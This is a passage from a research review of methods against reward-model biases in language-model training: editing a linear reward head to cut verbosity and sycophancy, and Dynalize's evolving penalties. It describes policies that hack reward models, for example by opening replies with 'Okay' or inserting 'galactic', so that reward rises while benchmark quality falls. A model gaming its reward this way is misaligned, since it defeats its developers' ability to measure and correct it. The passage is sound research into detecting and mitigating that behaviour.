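| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training Qwen on the original scores added 57 words to the average answer and barely improved quality, while training it on the edited scores added only 11 words and improved quality by 0.29 points. For Llama, the edit made answers shorter and less sycophantic with almost no change in quality. These results are the most direct evidence that editing a linear reward head can improve a trained policy.

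Liu, Miao and colleagues also report less verbosity and sycophancy, with similar quality, in best-of-N selection. They tested N = 16, 64 and 256, with both reward heads choosing from the same candidate answers. Because selection and training gave similar results, the GRPO findings are less likely to be a fluke of one training run.

The experiment used RM-Mistral, a favourable choice because the combined edits had improved its accuracy more than any other model's on two of the three benchmarks. The sycophancy ratings are all close to zero and the main results have no error bars, so the size of the reduction in sycophancy is uncertain. One language model supplied all the ratings, and if it gives padded answers lower ratings, shorter answers could get higher quality scores for that reason alone.

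The main results measure quality, verbosity, sycophancy and word count. They don't measure factual accuracy, or the confidence, hedging, formatting and emoji that BiasReducer can also edit. Confidence is the most important omission, because in the length-penalty experiment answers also became shorter without becoming more sycophantic, but the harm appeared in confidence and factual accuracy.

To test HARVE in a similar way, researchers could train one policy on legal questions with the original head and another with the edited head, then have lawyers check both sets of answers for correctness. They should also measure invented citations, omitted elements, hedging and length, since a policy could improve on some of these and get worse on others. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends using at least two starting policies from different model families, because the same correction can help one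 and harm another.

### Retraining on the exploits that a policy found

A developer could respond to substitution by correcting each new bias as it appears. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (October 2026) tested two versions of this idea in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. One adds penalties while the policy trains, and the other retrains the reward model.

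A 35B Qwen policy was trained for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling patients and writing stories, with a Bradley-Terry reward model for each. On both tasks, the reward model's score kept rising while the policy's score on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. By the end of training, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

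Their method, Dynalize, has a second language model read 32 of the policy's answers every five steps, together with their reward scores. It looks for suspicious patterns among the answers that training is reinforcing and can add one new penalty at a time. A smaller model then checks every answer, and each active penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 points:

reward = r − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

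The method drops a penalty once the pattern disappears from the sampled answers. The table gives scores on outside benchmarks at their peak and after the last step.

| Task | Reward model only, peak → final | With Dynalize, peak → final |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | 3.69 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 3.80 |
| Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | 58.9 → 54.8 | 62.1 → 60.5 |

Dynalize's scores peaked higher and fell less afterwards, but they still fell. GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize. But the final gap was slightly larger with a different judge, Kimi K3 (4.06, against 3.54 with GLM 5.2), so a shared preference between proposer and judge doesn't explain the result.

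Baldo and colleagues then used the discovered exploits to repair the counselling reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs from answers the policy had written during training. In each pair, the preferred answer triggered no penalties and scored highly under the original reward model, while the rejected answer triggered at least one penalty. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so training examples.

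A policy trained against the retrained reward model hacked it too. The reward score rose throughout training, while MindEval performance improved at first and then declined. The exploits were mostly different from those found with the original model. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on the fixed test set (78.48% for the original and 78.61% for the retrained one), so test accuracy did not indicate which exploits either would reward.

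This looks like substitution, but Baldo and colleagues didn't examine hidden states, so it isn't known whether the new exploits correspond to different directions. The way they built the pairs may also have contributed. Every preferred answer had to score in the top quarter according to the original reward model. If that model overrated a pattern that wasn't yet penalised, the pattern would be unusually common among the preferred answers, and retraining would reinforce it. If psychologists chose the preferred answers instead, the corrections wouldn't depend on the old scores, and researchers could see whether new exploits still appear.
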